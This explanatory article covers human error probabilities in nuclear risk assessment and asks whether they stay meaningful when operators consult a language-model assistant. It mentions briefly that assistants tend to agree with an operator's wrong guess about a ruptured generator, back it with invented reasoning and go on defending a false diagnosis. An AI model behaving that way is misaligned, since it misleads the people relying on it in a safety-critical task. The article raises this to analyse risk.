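# Whether numerical human error probabilities are meaningful for open-ended language-model advice

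## What a human error probability is, and why free-text advice puts it in doubt

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method of estimating how often a hazardous plant will have a serious accident and how bad the accident would be. Nuclear regulators and operators have used it since the 1970s, and engineers in chemical and other process plants use similar methods. People run these plants, so the estimate has to include the human error probability (HEP), which is the chance that someone fails to take a required action, such as closing a valve in time.

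Analysts developed human error probabilities (HEPs) for operators who worked from written procedures, instrument panels and one another's advice. A language model, a program that generates text in reply to text, gives a different kind of advice, because the operator can ask it anything and nobody has read the reply in advance. Some analysts would still estimate the operator's probability of failure, but others doubt that the number would mean anything.

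### Risk as three questions

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, defined risk as a "set of triplets". Each triplet contains the answers to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, uses the same three questions. According to the NRC's *Level 3 PRA Project*, modern assessments also include a fourth question, which is how much confidence the first three answers deserve.

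To answer them for a reactor, analysts start from an initiating event, meaning anything that disrupts normal operation. They then draw an event tree, which branches wherever a safety system could work or fail, or an operator could act or not. For a system's branch, they usually use a fault tree to trace the system's failure back to its parts. According to the NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, analysts estimate the frequency of every path that ends in damage to the reactor core, and the sum is the core damage frequency. Further levels of analysis estimate the release of radioactivity and then its effects on people and land.

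One example is a steam generator tube rupture in a pressurised water reactor. Radioactive water from the core flows through thousands of thin tubes in a steam generator and boils a separate supply of clean water outside them. If a tube breaks, radioactive water leaks into the clean water, and the crew has to work out which generator has the break and isolate it. The table gives a much simplified event tree with invented numbers. In this example, a rupture occurs once in 500 years of reactor operation, the crew fails to isolate the generator in time 4 times in 100, and back-up equipment then fails 1 time in 100.

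| Path after the rupture | Calculation | Frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Crew isolates the generator in time | 0.002 × 0.96 | 0.00192 |
| Crew fails, back-up equipment works | 0.002 × 0.04 × 0.99 | 0.0000792 |
| Crew fails, back-up equipment fails, core damage follows | 0.002 × 0.04 × 0.01 | 0.0000008 |

The 0.04 is the HEP. The last line multiplies by it, so if the true value were 0.4, core damage from this cause would be ten times as frequent.

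The credit that analysts give for recovery can greatly change a risk estimate. NRC staff checked and extended a 1994 study of tube ruptures at Unit 3 of the Oconee plant in South Carolina. Without credit for recovery from equipment failures and operator errors, the study and the staff both estimated the frequency of core damage at about 6 per 10,000 reactor-years. With that credit, the estimate fell to 3 or 4 per million, a reduction by a factor of 150 to 200. These figures combine the two kinds of recovery, so the share due to recovery from operator errors can't be separated out.

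### Two readings of one number

The failure in the middle of the event tree is a human failure event, which is the failure of a required action, defined by its effect on the plant. For example, "ruptured generator not isolated in time" is the same event whether the operator misread a gauge, argued too long with a colleague or turned the wrong valve. The human error probability (HEP) is the probability that this event occurs when the action is required, under stated conditions.

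Probability has two common meanings here. On the frequency reading, the HEP is the number of failures divided by the number of opportunities, as the number of opportunities becomes very large. NRC slides on human error data describe the ideal way to measure this: the same people repeat the same task thousands of times in an identical context, then do the same for every other context. No plant can arrange that, because ruptures are rare, crews differ, and experiencing a scenario once changes a crew.

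The frequency reading is hard to apply even to hardware. Lecturers at Politecnico di Milano (2024) describe an engineer who wants the failure probability of one particular valve. The engineer can use records of all industrial valves, a large sample but mostly unlike the valve in question, or records of the same model from the same maker in the same service, a sample too small to settle on a value. The lecturers call this the dilemma of similarity versus population size. They add that the frequency definition is not applicable to events with a probability near one in a million, because observers hardly ever see one.

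The other reading treats probability as a degree of belief. The HEP is then how strongly an assessor expects the failure, given everything the assessor knows. This requires no long run of trials, so the assessor can give an HEP even for an event that has never happened. The assessor must still state the event clearly, give an honest account of the information behind the belief, and be willing to revise it using Bayes' theorem when evidence arrives. For example, an assessor might start with a belief equivalent to having seen 1 failure in 25 attempts, which gives an HEP of 0.04. If simulator crews then fail 5 times in 25 attempts, pooling the two gives 6 failures in 50, and the assessor's HEP rises to 0.12.

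That sum is only as good as the assumption that the simulator crews resemble the real one. Under the belief reading, the analyst therefore doesn't need thousands of identical trials, but must still say which trials are relevant. Two assessors who disagree about that can follow the same rule and reach very different probabilities.

### How analysts calculate one

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a family of methods for finding, describing and often quantifying human failures that matter to safety. SPAR-H, which the NRC uses with its own plant risk models, is among the simplest, and its arithmetic fits on a worksheet. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) sets out the method in five steps.

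The analyst first decides whether the event involves diagnosis, action or both. Diagnosis covers all the mental work, from making sense of conflicting readings to merely deciding to act. Action means physically carrying out the task, such as pressing a button or turning a dial. Whaley and colleagues want analysts to include both unless they can justify leaving one out, since very few events in a plant model involve only pushing a switch. The reference entry *SPAR-H* lists base values of 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action.

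Next come the performance shaping factors, the conditions that raise or lower the chance of error. SPAR-H has eight: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, ergonomics (which includes the human-machine interface), fitness for duty, and work processes. The analyst gives each a level, and each level carries a multiplier. A factor stays at its nominal level, with a multiplier of 1, unless there is enough information to judge it and it really drives performance in the case at hand. The calculation is then

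HEP = base value × multiplier 1 × multiplier 2 × … × multiplier 8.

For the tube rupture, the diagnosis value starts at 0.01. Unexpected alarms put the crew under high stress, which doubles the value, and several ambiguous readings make the task moderately complex, which doubles it again. The other factors are nominal, so the result is 0.01 × 2 × 2 = 0.04, the value in the event tree. The analyst calculates the action part separately and adds it. If stress doubles that part too, it comes to 0.002 and the total to 0.042, which is still 0.04 for most purposes.

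With several bad conditions at once the product can exceed 1, and no probability can do that. SPAR-H then substitutes a corrected formula, in which M is the product of all the multipliers:

HEP = (base value × M) ÷ (base value × (M − 1) + 1).

With a base value of 0.01 and M at 500, simple multiplication would give 5. The corrected formula gives about 0.83.

Whaley and colleagues suggest that no single human error probability (HEP) should be set below 0.00001. Men in their forties die of heart attacks at a rate of roughly one in a million per hour, so an HEP of one in a million would make an operator's error no more likely than a fatal heart attack in a given hour. Such an estimate leaves out heart attacks and countless other unlikely causes of failure. For people responding to an accident, Whaley and colleagues expect HEPs between 0.1 and 0.0001.

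The arithmetic can make the result look more certain than its inputs are. For example, time pressure raises stress, so an analyst who rates both as adverse may count one cause twice. Whaley and colleagues warn against this and concede that no one can draw sharp lines between "nominal", "extra" and "expansive" time. Every multiplier depends on judgement. Later methods break that judgement into smaller pieces but do not remove it. The NRC's IDHEAS-ECA, for instance, covers detection, understanding, decision-making, action and coordination between teams.

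### A tube rupture and a typed question

Suppose an operator sees the water level in the reactor's pressuriser falling and the radiation reading on one of the steam lines rising. The operator suspects a tube rupture and asks a language-model assistant what is happening. The assistant answers in generated text and does not operate any equipment.

Much of the situation stays the same whatever anyone types. Whether a tube has broken, and in which generator, is still a physical fact, and the crew's task has not changed. In *Scenario 4*, a study guide to one operator examination, the crew has ten minutes to shut off the feedwater to the ruptured generator and must then shut off its steam flow. If they do not, the leak continues, the generator overfills, and its safety valve may lift, which opens a path to the outside air.

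The conversation with the assistant can vary in many ways. One operator lists six readings and asks for the likeliest cause. Another asks whether generator B has a rupture, a wording that suggests the answer is yes. A third forgets to mention the radiation monitor. Even when the question is the same, the assistant may word its reply differently each time, and the reply may name the right fault, offer four candidates, or fluently describe the wrong one. The operator may then ask follow-up questions, which nobody can list in advance and which use up some of the ten minutes. Between the test and the accident, the supplier may also replace the model, or the plant may change its instructions or the documents it draws on. The plant could prevent these changes by freezing the version, but fixing the operator's questions as well would turn the assistant into something else, such as a menu.

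In *AI and Operational Boundaries* (2026), Andreas Bye of the Halden project, a long-running international programme of control-room research in Norway, uses confinement to distinguish machine-learning controllers from language models. A controller that keeps the level in a tank has a limited set of inputs and outputs, so engineers can test it for the job it will do. Bye argues that confinement and testing can establish what can go wrong and how likely it is, while back-up safety systems take care of the consequences. Language models can produce false statements in a way that such controllers do not. For a model that helps to diagnose the state of the plant, Bye mostly raises questions about whether it would have to be right every time, whether it should suggest hypotheses or deliver a verdict, and whether operators will believe it when it is wrong and doubt it when it is right.

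SPAR-H covers computer software under ergonomics, which it rates as "missing/misleading", "poor", "nominal" or "good". An ordinary display stays at one level until it breaks or somebody redesigns it. An assistant could be good in one conversation and misleading in the next, even with the same crew and the same broken tube, so an analyst who picks a single level for the whole event is averaging over conversations that have not taken place.

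Dependence, HRA's term for the degree to which one failure makes another more likely, also complicates the analysis of events later in the accident. When failures are dependent, analysts cannot simply multiply their individual probabilities. Whaley and colleagues trace dependence to mindset: a crew that misunderstands the accident will get several actions wrong for the same reason, until new information corrects the misunderstanding. A language-model assistant could provide that information, but it could equally have caused the misunderstanding and go on defending it each time the operator asks.

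### Four tests of a meaningful number

The two readings of probability, and how a PRA uses it, suggest four conditions that an HEP should meet. The first three are close to the NRC's list for an ideal world. The fourth is less strict, because a decision seldom needs ideal data.

- Analysts can specify the failure.
- They can count the opportunities for it.
- Conditions are stable enough for evidence to carry over from one setting to another.
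- The evidence, or a bound based on it, is good enough for the decision.

In the tube-rupture case, failure is easy to define by what happens at the plant. The crew fails if it does not isolate the right generator within ten minutes. Defining failure as bad advice is hard, because the operator may ignore a wrong answer, which then does no harm, or may get a perfect answer in the twelfth minute, when it is too late to help. Some tasks, such as planning repairs after an unusual fault, have no single right action, so analysts can't define failure for them by a simple test of what happens at the plant.

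The number of opportunities for error also depends on where the failure is defined. If an operator asks six questions during one rupture, they count as one opportunity when the failure is defined at the plant, but could otherwise count as six. Defining it at the plant leaves very few real cases, so nearly all the evidence has to come from simulators. Somebody must then decide whether crews may word their own questions and whether to count a crew that never consults the assistant.

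Stability poses a dilemma similar to the one with valves, because assistants change between versions. An analyst can pool results from every version to get many trials, but these will include systems that differ from the one in the control room. Using only the current version leaves few trials. Operators also change. After a year of sound answers, they may check the assistant's advice less than they did in the first week. This tendency to follow a machine's output without an independent check is called automation bias, and it means that evidence can become outdated even when the software has not changed.

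How good the evidence must be depends on the decision. In the event tree, the frequency of core damage through this path is 0.00002 multiplied by the HEP. Suppose the plant's owners will accept 0.00005 per year from this cause. Then the plant passes even if the crew always fails, and nobody needs an HEP. If they will accept only 0.000005, the HEP must stay below 0.25. A bounding estimate, a deliberately pessimistic value such as 0.2, would then be enough, whether the true value is 0.04 or 0.08. If the limit is 0.000001, the HEP must be under 0.05, and the result depends heavily on the exact value of the two multipliers.

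Bye notes that engineers may report that an AI system answers correctly 94 per cent of the time, whereas nuclear process control requires failure rates of around one in a million. This gap is a good reason not to let a plant's safety depend on the assistant's answers, but a weaker reason to give up on an HEP, because people responding to accidents also fail far more often than that, and PRAs have always included them.

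### Two views and an alternative

Some hold that free-text advice is too open-ended to quantify. On this view, the 0.04 made sense because an analyst could describe the operator's surroundings once and expect them to stay as described. When the operator uses an assistant, there is no stable population of conversations from which to estimate a failure rate, and a new multiplier for "AI support" would be a guess, since there are hardly any data on crews who use language models. Treating the probability as a degree of belief would not help much either, because two careful assessors could defend values a hundredfold apart. Once in the event tree, the guess would look like every other number, and readers of the final core damage frequency could not see how little evidence supported it.

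The opposing view starts from the event tree, which needs a value at every branch. An analyst who declines to quantify the assistant's effect and keeps the old HEP has in practice assumed that the effect is zero. On this view, it is better to state a pessimistic bound openly and check whether the plant is still safe enough, which doesn't require believing that an HEP is accurate to the second decimal place. Bye broadly agrees. "We still have to rely on PRA", Bye writes, to find out how safe a plant is, and most modern HRA methods remain usable because they start from the human's role and not from the machine's design.

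A third option is to analyse the task without assigning a probability. Qualitative human reliability analysis sets out how the work can fail and what would prevent it. For the tube rupture, an analyst might note that the operator could leave out the radiation reading, that the assistant could name the wrong generator, or that the exchange could run past ten minutes. The plant could then require two instruments to agree before anyone isolates a generator, or limit the time allowed for consultation. Supporters argue that quantification fails in complex situations. Analysts who quantify need much of the same work anyway. SPAR-H offers no guidance on identifying human failure events, and Whaley and colleagues assume that someone has identified them before the analyst starts the worksheet. An analyst who stops after the qualitative work has a list of weaknesses and remedies, but no probability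 for one branch of the event tree.

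## How well error probabilities predicted real crews in simulators

It would be unfair to expect HEPs for crews with a language-model assistant to be more accurate than any that analysts have produced for crews without one. Researchers have tested analysts' accuracy by asking them to predict how licensed operators would handle a simulated accident, and then watching what the operators did. These tests were close to the best case for an HEP, because the crews followed written procedures and the failures were clearly defined, usually with a time limit.

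In an earlier test of single tasks in the 1990s, Barry Kirwan, a British human factors researcher, compared estimates from three methods (THERP, HEART and JHEDI) with known error rates for the same tasks. Most estimates came within a factor of ten. That margin is wide, since a tenfold error could decide whether the plant in the earlier event tree meets its limit.

### Fourteen crews at Halden

In a later test, analysts predicted how crews would handle whole accidents. According to the NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014), fourteen crews from one nuclear plant each worked through four scenarios in the Halden project's control-room simulator. Two were tube ruptures and two were total losses of feedwater, the clean water that the steam generators boil. Without feedwater, the generators dry out and stop carrying heat away from the reactor. A crew that cannot restore the supply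 has to "bleed and feed" by opening relief valves to let hot water out of the reactor system while pumping cold water in.

Each kind of accident had a simple and a complex version. In the complex tube rupture, a steam line broke at the same time, and the radiation readings that normally reveal a rupture were missing. In the complex loss of feedwater, the level gauges on two of the three generators failed and kept showing water that was no longer there. The procedure required crews to start bleed and feed once two gauges fell below 12 per cent, but only the one working gauge could fall that low. HRA specialists call this an error-forcing context, a combination of plant conditions and human circumstances in which a wrong action looks right.

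Thirteen teams of analysts from regulators, industry and research institutes produced fourteen sets of predictions. They could not visit the plant, so they worked from an information package on the scenarios, the procedures, the crews' training and the control room. The scenarios contained fifteen human failure events in total. For each one, the teams estimated a human error probability (HEP), named the conditions most likely to cause trouble and described how crews would get into difficulty.

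The organisers kept the comparison blind. The crews did not know the scenarios beforehand, the Halden staff judged the crews without seeing the predictions, and the assessors reviewed the predictions before they learned how the crews had done. However, the analysts saw results from the tube ruptures before they made their predictions for the loss of feedwater.

The simulator differed from the crews' own plant. Each crew had three people, fewer than the plant would have in a real emergency, and used screens instead of their usual panels. Technical problems cut the usable loss-of-feedwater runs from fourteen to ten. The table covers four of the required actions and gives the number of crews that failed at each.

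| Required action | Failures, simple version | Failures, complex version |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the ruptured generator in time | 1 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Cool the reactor quickly | 1 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Lower the reactor's pressure quickly | 1 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Start bleed and feed before the generators dry out | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The complications hurt performance most when the crews had to work out what was happening. In the simple rupture, all fourteen crews isolated the right generator, though one did so too late. In the complex rupture, every crew eventually isolated it, but half missed the time limit. Cooling the reactor was no harder in the complex version, partly because a cooling method that had caused problems for some crews in the simple version was unavailable.

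The sharpest contrast came from a relief valve that crews used to lower the pressure. In seven runs, the valve leaked after the crew had closed it, and a glance at its indicator would not reveal the leak. All seven crews failed to detect it within five minutes. In seven other runs with the same time limit, the crew could see that the valve was not closing, and all seven dealt with it in time.

Failure counts also do not show why crews succeeded. Of the three crews that started bleed and feed in time despite the broken gauges, only one did so because an operator noticed that the readings were wrong. The other two had unintentionally let the reactor pressure rise, which met a second criterion for starting, so they counted as successes without finding the fault. A crew with an assistant could also succeed by accident, so a good outcome at the plant would not show that the advice was good.

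### What the analysts had predicted

Even without the highest and lowest value for each event, the predicted HEPs varied by as much as a factor of 100 for the tube ruptures and a factor of ten or slightly more for the loss of feedwater. Taken together, they ranked the four hardest tube-rupture events correctly but hardly distinguished between the five easier ones. The crews' results did not clearly separate all of those five either.

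Many of the HEPs for the hardest events were too low. One team, which used a simplified version of THERP called ASEP, gave an HEP of 0.025 for the hidden valve leak that all seven crews missed. Another, which combined ASEP with THERP, gave 0.02 for isolating the generator in the complex rupture, where half the crews failed. Both teams had assumed that a crew needs no further diagnosis once it is in the right procedure, so their HEPs covered only errors in carrying out the steps. But the crews had to keep interpreting the plant as they worked through the procedure.

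No method did best throughout. With ATHEANA, developed for the NRC, and MERMOS, from the French utility EDF, analysts build detailed stories of how a crew could fail. These methods were better for tasks where crews had to assess a situation and decide what to do. Their stories often matched what crews did, but their HEPs were not reliably closer to the results. Methods that multiply performance shaping factors, such as SPAR-H, were better suited to analyzing how crews carried out actions. Results also depended on the analysts' work, and a thorough qualitative analysis could make a simple method competitive.

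No method gave consistently high or consistently low values. This is a problem for regulators, who often assume that simple methods err on the side of caution and use them for screening. The NRC warned, based on the evidence from Halden, that perhaps none of the methods, including SPAR-H and ASEP, is suitable for a conservative bounding analysis.

Analysts erred in the opposite direction when they estimated dependence, the effect of one failure on the chance of another. Seven crews had missed their first chance to start bleed and feed, and most analysis teams assumed that this made a second failure more likely. The first ASEP team put its probability at 0.312. All seven crews recovered before the reactor core would have been damaged. By then they had more time and no longer had to try to restore feedwater as well. They also kept receiving new evidence from the plant, and the broken gauges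 had become easier to recognise because their readings stayed flat.

### The same method in different hands

Most methods at Halden had only one team, so a poor prediction could have come from the method or from the team using it. The exception was SPAR-H, which had two teams, one from the NRC and one from Idaho National Laboratory. The Idaho team included April Whaley, lead author of the step-by-step guidance for SPAR-H. The NRC team's HEPs for the difficult events were too low, but the Idaho team's were not.

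The two teams filled in the same worksheet differently. For most events, the NRC team counted only action, which has a base value of 0.001. Including diagnosis would have raised the base value elevenfold, to 0.011, before any multipliers. The NRC team also rated the misleading instruments under complexity, while the Idaho team rated them under ergonomics, which can raise the HEP much further. Both teams could cite SPAR-H's guidance in support.

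*A Model-Based Approach to HRA*, by Oxstrand, Kelly and colleagues, describes similar disagreement in an earlier study, done at Ispra in the 1980s. Teams modelled the same human failure events in considerably different ways, and much of the difference in their human error probabilities came from how they had divided each event into smaller tasks.

*The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016), a follow-up, examined the problem directly by having several teams apply each of four methods: ASEP, SPAR-H, ATHEANA and a pair of methods that analysts use together, CBDT and HCR/ORE. The crews came from one American plant and used its training simulator. This time the analysts could visit the plant and interview its operators and trainers, as they would for a real assessment. The experiment covered four crews, three scenarios and five human failure events (Liao, 2015, *Insights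 from Pilot Testing of the IDHEAS HRA Method*). The scenarios were a plain tube rupture, a loss of feedwater followed by a rupture, and a loss of cooling water to important equipment.

The results largely agreed with those from Halden. Visiting the plant gave analysts better information, but those using the same method could still reach different answers. Forester and colleagues traced the differences to several kinds of judgement. Teams formed different impressions from their interviews with trainers. They disagreed about how long a task would take and which performance shaping factor should represent a given difficulty. They also used different criteria for crediting a crew with correcting its own error, and a wish to be conservative influenced some teams.

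Analysts disagree this much even about a fixed procedure and a known set of instruments, so they will probably disagree about an assistant too. Disagreement alone would not show that the assisted case is different. Stronger evidence of a difference would be teams watching the same assisted crews and still giving estimates that differed by far more than a factor of 100.

### Why a few crews cannot confirm a small probability

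Fourteen crews are enough for researchers to recognise a very difficult task, but too few to tell whether an easy one has a human error probability of 0.01 or 0.001. If the true value is 0.001, there is a 98.6 per cent chance that all fourteen crews will succeed. If it is 0.05, fifty times higher, that chance is still 49 per cent.

The Halden researchers expressed this with Bayes' theorem. For the loss-of-feedwater results, they began with a belief that favoured no particular value and updated it with the number of failures. The average of the updated belief is

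estimated HEP = (failures + 0.5) ÷ (crews + 1).

Seven failures among ten crews give an estimated error probability of 0.68, with a 90 per cent range whose upper end is only about twice its lower end. No failures among fourteen crews give an estimate of about 0.03, but the range runs from 0.0001 to 0.13, so predictions of 0.001 and 0.1 would both be consistent with the evidence. With the four crews of the American study, the same formula gives an estimate of 0.1 even if nobody fails.

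The NRC therefore gave more weight to other evidence, such as near misses and the difficulties that successful crews overcame, which let the researchers rank events with the same number of failures. A ranking can show that an analyst has misjudged which task is harder, but it does not measure the error probability, so it cannot confirm a prediction of 0.001.

Confirming an error probability as low as 0.001 by observation would take far more crews than any plant employs. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) write in *A Dynamic and High-Precision Method for Scenario-Based HRA Synthetic Data Collection* that seeing one natural error at that probability could take up to 1,000 data points. Even with 1,000, the chance of seeing at least one error is only about 63 per cent. Software engineers face the same limit when a program passes every test, because there may have been too few tests to reveal a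 rare failure.

### What newer data have changed

Researchers can get more data from the same crews by counting smaller tasks. A crew may start bleed and feed once in a simulator session, but it reads gauges and moves between procedures many times. The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute collects such observations from full-scale simulators in a database called HuREX. The NRC's SACADA system collects data on operators' performance in simulator training.

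*The EMBRACE Methodology for Human Reliability Analysis* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a Korean method built on HuREX. The method divides procedures into 22 types of small task and gives each a basic error probability from the simulator data. The probability is 0.00011 for reading a simple value, 0.00216 for diagnosing, and 0.00562 for transferring to another procedure. The analyst multiplies these probabilities by factors for conditions such as stress and poor procedures, adds up the results, and reduces the total to allow for crew members correcting one another.

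The method then adds the probability that the crew runs out of time:

probability of being too late = 1 − Φ(ln(time available ÷ time required) ÷ 0.3403).

Here Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value, and 0.3403 reflects how much response times varied in the Korean simulators. If a crew has ten minutes for a task that typically takes five, the formula gives about 0.02. If consulting an assistant adds two minutes to the task, the result rises to about 0.15, even if the advice is perfect. The calculation assumes that crews who type questions vary in speed as much as crews who follow procedures. The Korean data cannot establish this.

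Larger databases have not removed the uncertainty. For an HEP below 0.001, Kim and colleagues use a 90 per cent range from a tenth of the median to ten times the median. Their method gives crew dynamics a multiplier of 1, which leaves the result unchanged, although differences in teamwork helped to explain why some Halden crews did better than others. Adding up errors in the written steps could also miss a failure like the hidden valve leak, where the steps themselves led crews to move on. None of the 22 task types covers asking a question in free text or judging a generated reply.

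The NRC developed its IDHEAS method with the Electric Power Research Institute, partly to reduce differences between analysts. Liao reports that an early version relied on experts' estimates because real-world data were lacking. For the later version, IDHEAS-ECA, NRC staff gathered data from plant operation, simulators, laboratory experiments and other industries. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra organised this material into 27 tables in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*. They acknowledge that the uncertainties in older methods were sometimes large enough to affect the reliability of regulatory decisions.

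This gives IDHEAS-ECA a firmer basis than expert opinion alone, but it brings back the trade-off between similarity and population size, because tasks in other industries may not resemble those in a control room. Xiao and colleagues still describe HRA data as particularly scarce, and SACADA and HuREX as labour-intensive. To address this, they train a language model to estimate operators' workload in a given scenario. Such estimates may help explain why people make errors, but they do not add observed failures to the data.

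### What this implies for crews with an assistant

HEPs were never precise, but the relief valve case at Halden is good evidence that an assistant could still make a real difference to how crews perform. Crews there succeeded or failed because of the information they had, and an assistant changes that information. An assistant that recognised a tube rupture without the radiation readings might have saved the seven crews that ran out of time. It might also have talked the one observant operator out of a sound conclusion if it had accepted the two broken level gauges as correct.

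The Halden crews varied a great deal even without an assistant. They took different routes through the same procedures, and analysts who expected the procedures to make crews act alike were often wrong. Taken together, the predictions still identified the hardest events, and the NRC concluded that HRA can predict crew performance, although it needs important improvements. Adding another source of variation therefore does not necessarily make HEPs useless.

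Predicting an HEP from a description of the task is harder for free-text advice than it was at Halden, because an assistant could mislead each crew in a different way. In Halden's complex loss of feedwater scenario, every crew had the same two broken gauges, and the analysts knew about them in advance. Differences in the advice are less of an obstacle to measuring a large effect in a simulator.

For example, suppose that crews fail a task 4 times in 100 without an assistant, and researchers test fourteen crews with a particular assistant to see whether it raises this to 40 in 100. The chance of three or more failures is less than 2 per cent if the HEP is still 0.04, and about 96 per cent if it has risen to 0.4. A trial the size of the Halden trial could therefore detect a tenfold increase, which is enough to change the conclusion about the plant in the earlier event tree. The result would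 apply to the version of the assistant that the crews used and to the kinds of accident in the trial.

The choice of accidents matters especially for a bounding estimate. In three of the Halden events, crews failed at a rate above 0.2, a value that may sound pessimistic, and in all three the instruments hid or obscured the fault. Trials in which the assistant is usually right would provide little evidence about such cases. An analyst needs to see what crews do when the assistant is wrong and the instruments seem to support its answer. Without that evidence, the only safe bound is 1, which assumes that the crew always fails.

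## Adding a language-model assistant to three nuclear methods

In 2026, Michael Hildebrandt of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, the home of the Halden project, wrote six reports on language models in nuclear plants. The Nuclear AI Wiki, an online reference work, summarises them. In the fifth, he applied three existing methods (ATHEANA, IDHEAS-ECA and SPAR-H) to scenarios in which an operator has an AI adviser. According to the wiki's summary, *Report 5*, he found that none of the methods can represent the adviser without changes.

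All the values in the study are illustrative, but its structure is useful because it shows where wrong advice would enter a calculation and which probabilities an analyst would have to find. As of April 2026, nobody had measured how often operators make errors when a language model advises them in a nuclear setting. According to the Nuclear AI Wiki's *Human Reliability Analysis*, credible figures will require simulator studies.

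### From dangerous scenarios to a number

Hildebrandt recommends using the methods in a fixed order, set out in the Nuclear AI Wiki's *HRA Methods Compared for AI-Assisted Operations*. The analyst uses ATHEANA to find the scenarios in which advice could be dangerous, then IDHEAS-ECA to work out how the operator would fail in them, and finally SPAR-H to calculate a human error probability (HEP).

The NRC designed ATHEANA as a structured search for error-forcing contexts and for errors of commission, in which someone takes a wrong action rather than omitting a required one. Hildebrandt extends the method by treating wrong advice as part of the context. Suppose that generator A has the broken tube, but the operator suspects generator B and asks the assistant to confirm it. Language models tend to agree with the person asking, which researchers call sycophancy, and they can support a false answer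 with fluent, invented reasoning. If the assistant agrees, the operator has what looks like an expert second opinion in favour of isolating the wrong generator. An analyst following the Nuclear AI Wiki's *ATHEANA* would ask which plant conditions could produce the wrong advice, how it would fit the operator's expectations, and why the operator might not recognise the error.

It helps to do this first because an analyst who began with the assistant's overall accuracy might never think of one particular gauge failing. An assistant that is right 99 times in 100 across all questions may still be wrong most of the time when that gauge has failed.

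With IDHEAS-ECA, analysts divide a task into five functions and estimate the chance of failure in each. The Nuclear AI Wiki's *IDHEAS-ECA* lists four new ways to fail when an assistant is present.

| New failure | Function | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Alert fatigue | Detection | After many trivial messages, the operator stops reading them and misses an important one |
| Mode confusion | Understanding | The operator misjudges what the assistant knows or how confident it is |
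| Automation bias | Decision-making | The operator follows wrong advice without an independent check |
| Reconciliation failure | "Teamwork" | The operator accepts or dismisses a conflicting answer without finding out why it conflicts |

For SPAR-H, Hildebrandt proposes two extra performance shaping factors: the assistant's reliability on the type of task, and trust calibration, or how closely the operator's trust matches that reliability. Both would act as multipliers, like the existing eight. The Nuclear AI Wiki's *Performance Shaping Factors* adds the quality of the assistant's communication and how specific its recommendations are, since a precise wrong instruction is more dangerous than a vague remark. None of these factors has an empirical basis for its values, so an analyst who rated the assistant's reliability as poor could not say whether the multiplier should be 3 or 30.

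SPAR-H is an odd choice for the last step. IDHEAS-ECA already produces an HEP, and Hildebrandt himself finds that SPAR-H is the least able of the three methods to account for an assistant. An analyst who followed the sequence would describe in detail how operators could go wrong and then reduce that description to one or two multipliers.

### Where the assistant fits in IDHEAS-ECA

Hildebrandt considers IDHEAS-ECA the easiest of the three to extend. He argues that its fifth function, "teamwork", already covers how crew members work together, so an analyst could treat the assistant as one more member.

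The NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, the 2022 report that defines the method, calls the fifth function "interteam coordination" and defines it more narrowly, as work between separate teams, such as the control-room crew and operators elsewhere in the plant. Whatever happens within the control-room crew belongs to the other four functions. An earlier NRC framework, published in 2016, called the fifth function "teamwork". The wiki's entry also cites the NRC report on a different method, which applies only to plants running at power.

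An operator who types a question to the assistant in the control room is working within one team. If the answer conflicts with the operator's own view, the analyst should place the problem under understanding, which in the NRC's list includes resolving conflicts in information. The fifth function, coordination between teams, would apply if engineers in a separate support centre consulted the assistant and passed its advice to the control room. The method combines the failure probabilities of all the functions a task needs, so an analyst who entered the same conversation under two functions would count it twice.

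For each function, the analyst starts from a base probability, which depends on how familiar the scenario is, how complex the task is, and whether the necessary information is available and reliable. Seventeen other factors can then raise it:

probability of failure = base × (1 + sum of (weight − 1) over all factors) ÷ recovery factor.

With a base of 0.01 and two factors weighted 2 and 3, the result is 0.04, whereas multiplying the weights, as SPAR-H does, would give 0.06. The recovery factor stays at 1 unless the analyst can show that the crew would have a real chance to notice and correct the error.

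Like the Korean method, IDHEAS-ECA has a separate term for running out of time. The NRC suggests a spread of 0.28, on a logarithmic scale, for the time that control-room crews need. If a crew has exactly ten minutes for a task that typically takes seven with the assistant, the chance of being late is about 0.10. If conversations with the assistant doubled the spread, the chance would rise to about 0.26, even if the typical time and the advice stayed the same.

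### Right or wrong, followed or overridden

Hildebrandt also adds branches to the event tree. In the Nuclear AI Wiki's *PSA Integration*, each decision that involves the assistant has four possible outcomes.

| Advice | Operator's response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Follows it | Success |
| Right | Overrides it | Possible error |
| Wrong | Follows it | Possible error |
| Wrong | Overrides it | Success |

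The branches lead to a simple formula. Let w be the chance that the advice is wrong, a the chance that the operator follows wrong advice, and o the chance that the operator fails despite right advice. If following wrong advice always ends in failure and overriding it always ends in success, then

HEP = w·a + (1 − w)·o.

The table shows two cases. All the inputs are invented.

| | Advice rarely wrong, operators sceptical | Advice often wrong, operators trusting |
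|---|---|---|
| Chance of wrong advice (w) | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Chance of following it (a) | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Chance of failing despite right advice (o) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| HEP | 0.011 | 0.069 |

In the first case, wrong advice accounts for less than a tenth of the HEP, and a better assistant would hardly change it. In the second, wrong advice accounts for almost nine tenths. In a preliminary analysis, Hildebrandt likewise found that the assistant's reliability and the operator's automation bias dominate the uncertainty in the results.

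SPAR-H gave an HEP of 0.04 for the tube rupture without an assistant. The first assistant's HEP is lower than this and the second's is higher, so on these inputs the first would help and the second would do harm. Where data are lacking, Hildebrandt suggests assuming pessimistic values and checking whether the assistant still has a net benefit. The most pessimistic value for a is 1, meaning that operators follow every wrong answer. The HEP then stays below 0.04 only if the advice is wrong less than about 3 per cent of the time.

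The formula is too kind in one respect, because a crew that rejects wrong advice must still find the right answer, with less time left. At Halden, seven of fourteen crews missed the time limit in the complex tube rupture with nobody misleading them. If f is the chance of failing after rejecting wrong advice, the formula becomes

HEP = w·a + w·(1 − a)·f + (1 − w)·o.

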